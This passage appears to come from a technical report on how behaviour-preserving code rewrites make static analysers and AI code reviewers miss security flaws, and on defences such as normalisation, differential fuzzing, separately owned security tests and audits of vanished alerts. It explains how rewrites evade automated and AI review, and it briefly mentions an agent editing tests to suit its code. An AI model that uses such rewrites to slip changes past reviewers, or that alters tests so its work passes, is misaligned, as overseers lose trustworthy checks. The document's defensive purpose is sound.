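Other studies search for faults in the analysers instead of measuring a rate. In *Combining LLM and Dynamic Analysis for Universal Testing*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested six analysers for Java and Rust, including Semgrep, Infer and SonarQube, on 4,830 variants of programs from the tools' own test suites and documentation. They found 66 faults: 35 misses, 17 false alarms and 14 crashes. Variants that preserved the program's behaviour exposed 31 of these, and variants in which a model had repaired or added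 a flaw exposed the rest. One analyser still reported a memory error after the model had fixed it.

Nnorom, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *StaAgent*, used a similar method and found 64 faulty rules in five Java analysers, although the tools' developers had confirmed or fixed only five of the rules at the time of writing. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024) reports 12 misses and 2 false alarms in three analysers. Both studies that count misses and false alarms separately found more misses. Zhang and colleagues did so partly because they started from code that the tools already flagged, where a changed verdict is usually a lost warning.

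Designers of analysers expect some of these errors. Of the 99 papers in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* that discuss their tool's limits, 52 mention approximations and 29 mention language features the tool doesn't handle.

### AI reviewers and refactored code

Rewriting code also affects AI reviewers, even though they have no fixed list of forms to match. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues had agents search C and C++ projects for a known flaw and produce an input that crashes the program. They derived 21 kinds of refactoring from real commits and applied each to the projects. After each edit, they ran the project's tests and confirmed that the original crash still happened.

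Across six combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate fell from 32.8% on the original code to 20.4% on the refactored code. The strongest combination, GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex, fell from 63.3% to 36.8%. Spending four times as much on each attempt still left it about 20 percentage points below its result on the original code. However, a few refactorings made flaws easier for the weaker combinations to find.

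These figures probably overstate the drop. The researchers selected tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved in their original form, so results had more room to get worse than better. Producing a crash is also harder than marking a pull request for review. But Zhu and colleagues saw the same instability in real project histories, where an agent could find a flaw in one commit and miss it in the next. If an AI reviewer flags a pull request and a later commit tidies the code, a second review that finds nothing is weak evidence that somebody fixed the problem.

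Smaller trained detectors have the same weakness. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) applied four behaviour-preserving edits to its test functions, and most models then detected fewer flaws. *SoK* (2025) compared seven models and found little correlation between accuracy on unmodified code and resistance to rewriting, so ordinary benchmark scores are little help in choosing a steadier model.

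### Signals that survive a rewrite

Suppose a developer restructures code within a file, and neither the behaviour nor the file's path changes. The signals respond differently:

| Signal | Effect of the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Path rule | None, because the rule doesn't read the code |
| Deleted-lines or keyword rule | Often changes, because the rule depends on exact words |
| Pattern on the syntax tree | Survives reformatting, but restructuring can change it |
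| Data-flow analysis | Usually survives, but can lose track of the data |
| Search for a check on every path | Survives if the code still calls the check by a name the tool knows |
| AI reviewer | Can change, even after a small edit |
| Solver comparison of restricted policies | None |
| Test that sends a forbidden request | None, because the test observes only the response |

In Cao and colleagues' study, CodeQL's data-flow analysis still raised the alert on all 45 rewrites that only passed a value through extra variables.

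### Putting code into a standard form

A tool can convert equivalent forms into one standard form before it applies the rules. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (2020) used this method to identify who wrote a program, for instance by turning every `for` loop into a `while` loop. A normaliser for the invoice code could replace `is_owner` with the comparison it stands for and simplify the result. Both versions would then contain the same ownership check, so the tool would no longer flag the change needlessly.

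The team has to write and test every conversion, and a mistake in one is dangerous. If a conversion treats the check that skips ownerless invoices as equivalent to the original check, no later rule will detect that the change weakened it.

Language models can do some of this work, but not reliably. Zhu and colleagues had an agent rewrite the altered code into a clearer form before searching it for flaws. When the agent knew which type of edit had been made, this recovered 25.9 percentage points of its success rate on artificial edits, but only 3.5 on refactorings from real commits. Another approach is to give a model a graph of the code's relationships instead of the full text. According to *LLMxCPG* (2025), extracting only the relevant part of such a graph makes a detector resistant to surface changes.

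### Comparing what the two versions do

Differential fuzzing runs the old and new versions on many generated inputs and reports any difference in behaviour. Dristi and Dwyer used 1,000 inputs for each whole program and 2,000 for each function. For the invoice endpoint, a team could start both versions with the same test data, send them identical requests from different callers, and flag any request that the old version refused and the new one allows. The team should also compare the audit records.

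Random requests are weakest at covering rare cases. If one invoice in 1,000 has no owner, 1,000 random requests have a 63% chance of including at least one such invoice, and 2,000 have an 86% chance. If the test database contains no ownerless invoices, the chance is zero however many requests the team sends. Copying unusual kinds of record into the test data therefore helps more than sending extra requests.

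The main drawback is running time. Dristi and Dwyer used only 100 programs from each of two larger collections because of it, even though their programs had no database to reset between runs. The comparison also executes the pull request's code, so it needs an isolated job.

A language model can judge equivalence without running the code, but its answer is more useful when someone can check it. Gheyi and colleagues required a model that reported a behaviour change to supply a test with different outcomes on the two versions. GPT-5.4 classified 93.8% of the 226 faulty refactorings correctly, and GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that can run on a desktop computer, reached 80.5%. Most of the faults were compilation errors, and no program was longer than 28 lines. The collection included no harmless refactorings, so the study gives no false-positive rate.

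A verdict of "equivalent" deserves less trust because no single test can prove it. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) examined detectors that judge whether two pieces of code do the same job. Rewriting the code turned correct judgments into wrong ones more often than the reverse. On one dataset, GPT-OSS's F1 score fell by an average of 27 points. Such a detector, like an AI reviewer, should therefore add flags but never remove them.

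### Flagging everything outside a list of safe changes

A team can also flag every change that doesn't match a short list of safe forms. A change that weakens security in an unfamiliar way then gets reviewed because its form isn't on the list. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the tool only has to examine the code's text, not determine its behaviour. For example, it can recognise a formatting change that leaves the syntax tree identical. The list can't include every comment change, because some comments switch off a scanner's rules.

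This policy produces a very large number of flags. If 250 of 1,000 weekly pull requests match the list, reviewers must read the other 750. At 15 minutes each, that is about 188 hours a week, or nearly five people working full time. If the policy covered only the login code and the invoice endpoints, where perhaps 20 changes a week fall outside the list, review would take five hours a week. It would still miss the import script, which is outside both areas.

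### Tests that another team owns

Cao and colleagues recommend independent evidence, such as a security test or a manual inspection, whenever an alert disappears. A security team can keep a set of tests for forbidden behaviour in a folder that only its members may approve changes to. For invoices, the tests might require that:

- a stranger gets a 403;
- a colleague from the same company as the owner gets a 403;
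- an invoice with no owner returns a 403 to every customer;
- every successful read leaves an audit record.

None of these tests depends on how anyone writes the endpoint. The ownerless-invoice test catches the rare-case change. The colleague test catches the shared user IDs only if it creates its customers through the real import script. If it inserts them directly into the database with separate IDs, it will pass and miss the problem.

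Separate ownership keeps an agent from editing a test to suit its code, but it slows legitimate work. When the company decides to let accountants read invoices, the developers may have to wait for the security team to update the tests. The security team is also most likely to omit tests for unusual forms of harm.

### Checking several changes together

The two pull requests that each removed one of a pair of `require_admin` calls were harmful only in combination. Such changes can also be months apart and in different parts of the code. Suppose that in March the company lets support staff read a customer's invoices while that customer has an open support ticket. In May, a different team stops closing old tickets automatically. Each change is reasonable, and the May one doesn't touch any permission code. Together they give support staff lasting access to the invoices of every customer whose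 ticket nobody closes by hand.

The effects of rewrites add up in a similar way. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate averaged 34.4% when Zhu and colleagues applied three refactorings separately, and fell to 20.0% when they combined them.

A scheduled job can compare the current code with the last version that a person reviewed thoroughly, instead of with yesterday's base branch. Behaviour tests suit this better than a diff, because a month of changes is too long to read closely. The comparison will also report every weakening that the company intended, so the team needs to record approved ones and exclude them. Otherwise reviewers will have to judge the accountant feature again every month.

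### Auditing alerts that disappear

A random sample of all unflagged changes contains very few misses, so a team can learn more by sampling alerts that disappeared after an edit. For each one, a reviewer traces the data or the permission check by hand and decides whether the edit fixed the flaw or only changed the code's form.

Suppose 40 alerts disappear in a month, but 5 of the flaws they flagged are still in the code. Checking four of those alerts at random has a 43% chance of finding at least one remaining flaw, and checking ten has a 78% chance. Each flaw found also gives the team a new test case for its rules. Rewriting known flaws can supply more test cases at little expense. All 514 rewrites in Cao and colleagues' main experiment cost about $23 in model use, not counting the time people spent checking by hand that each flaw had survived.
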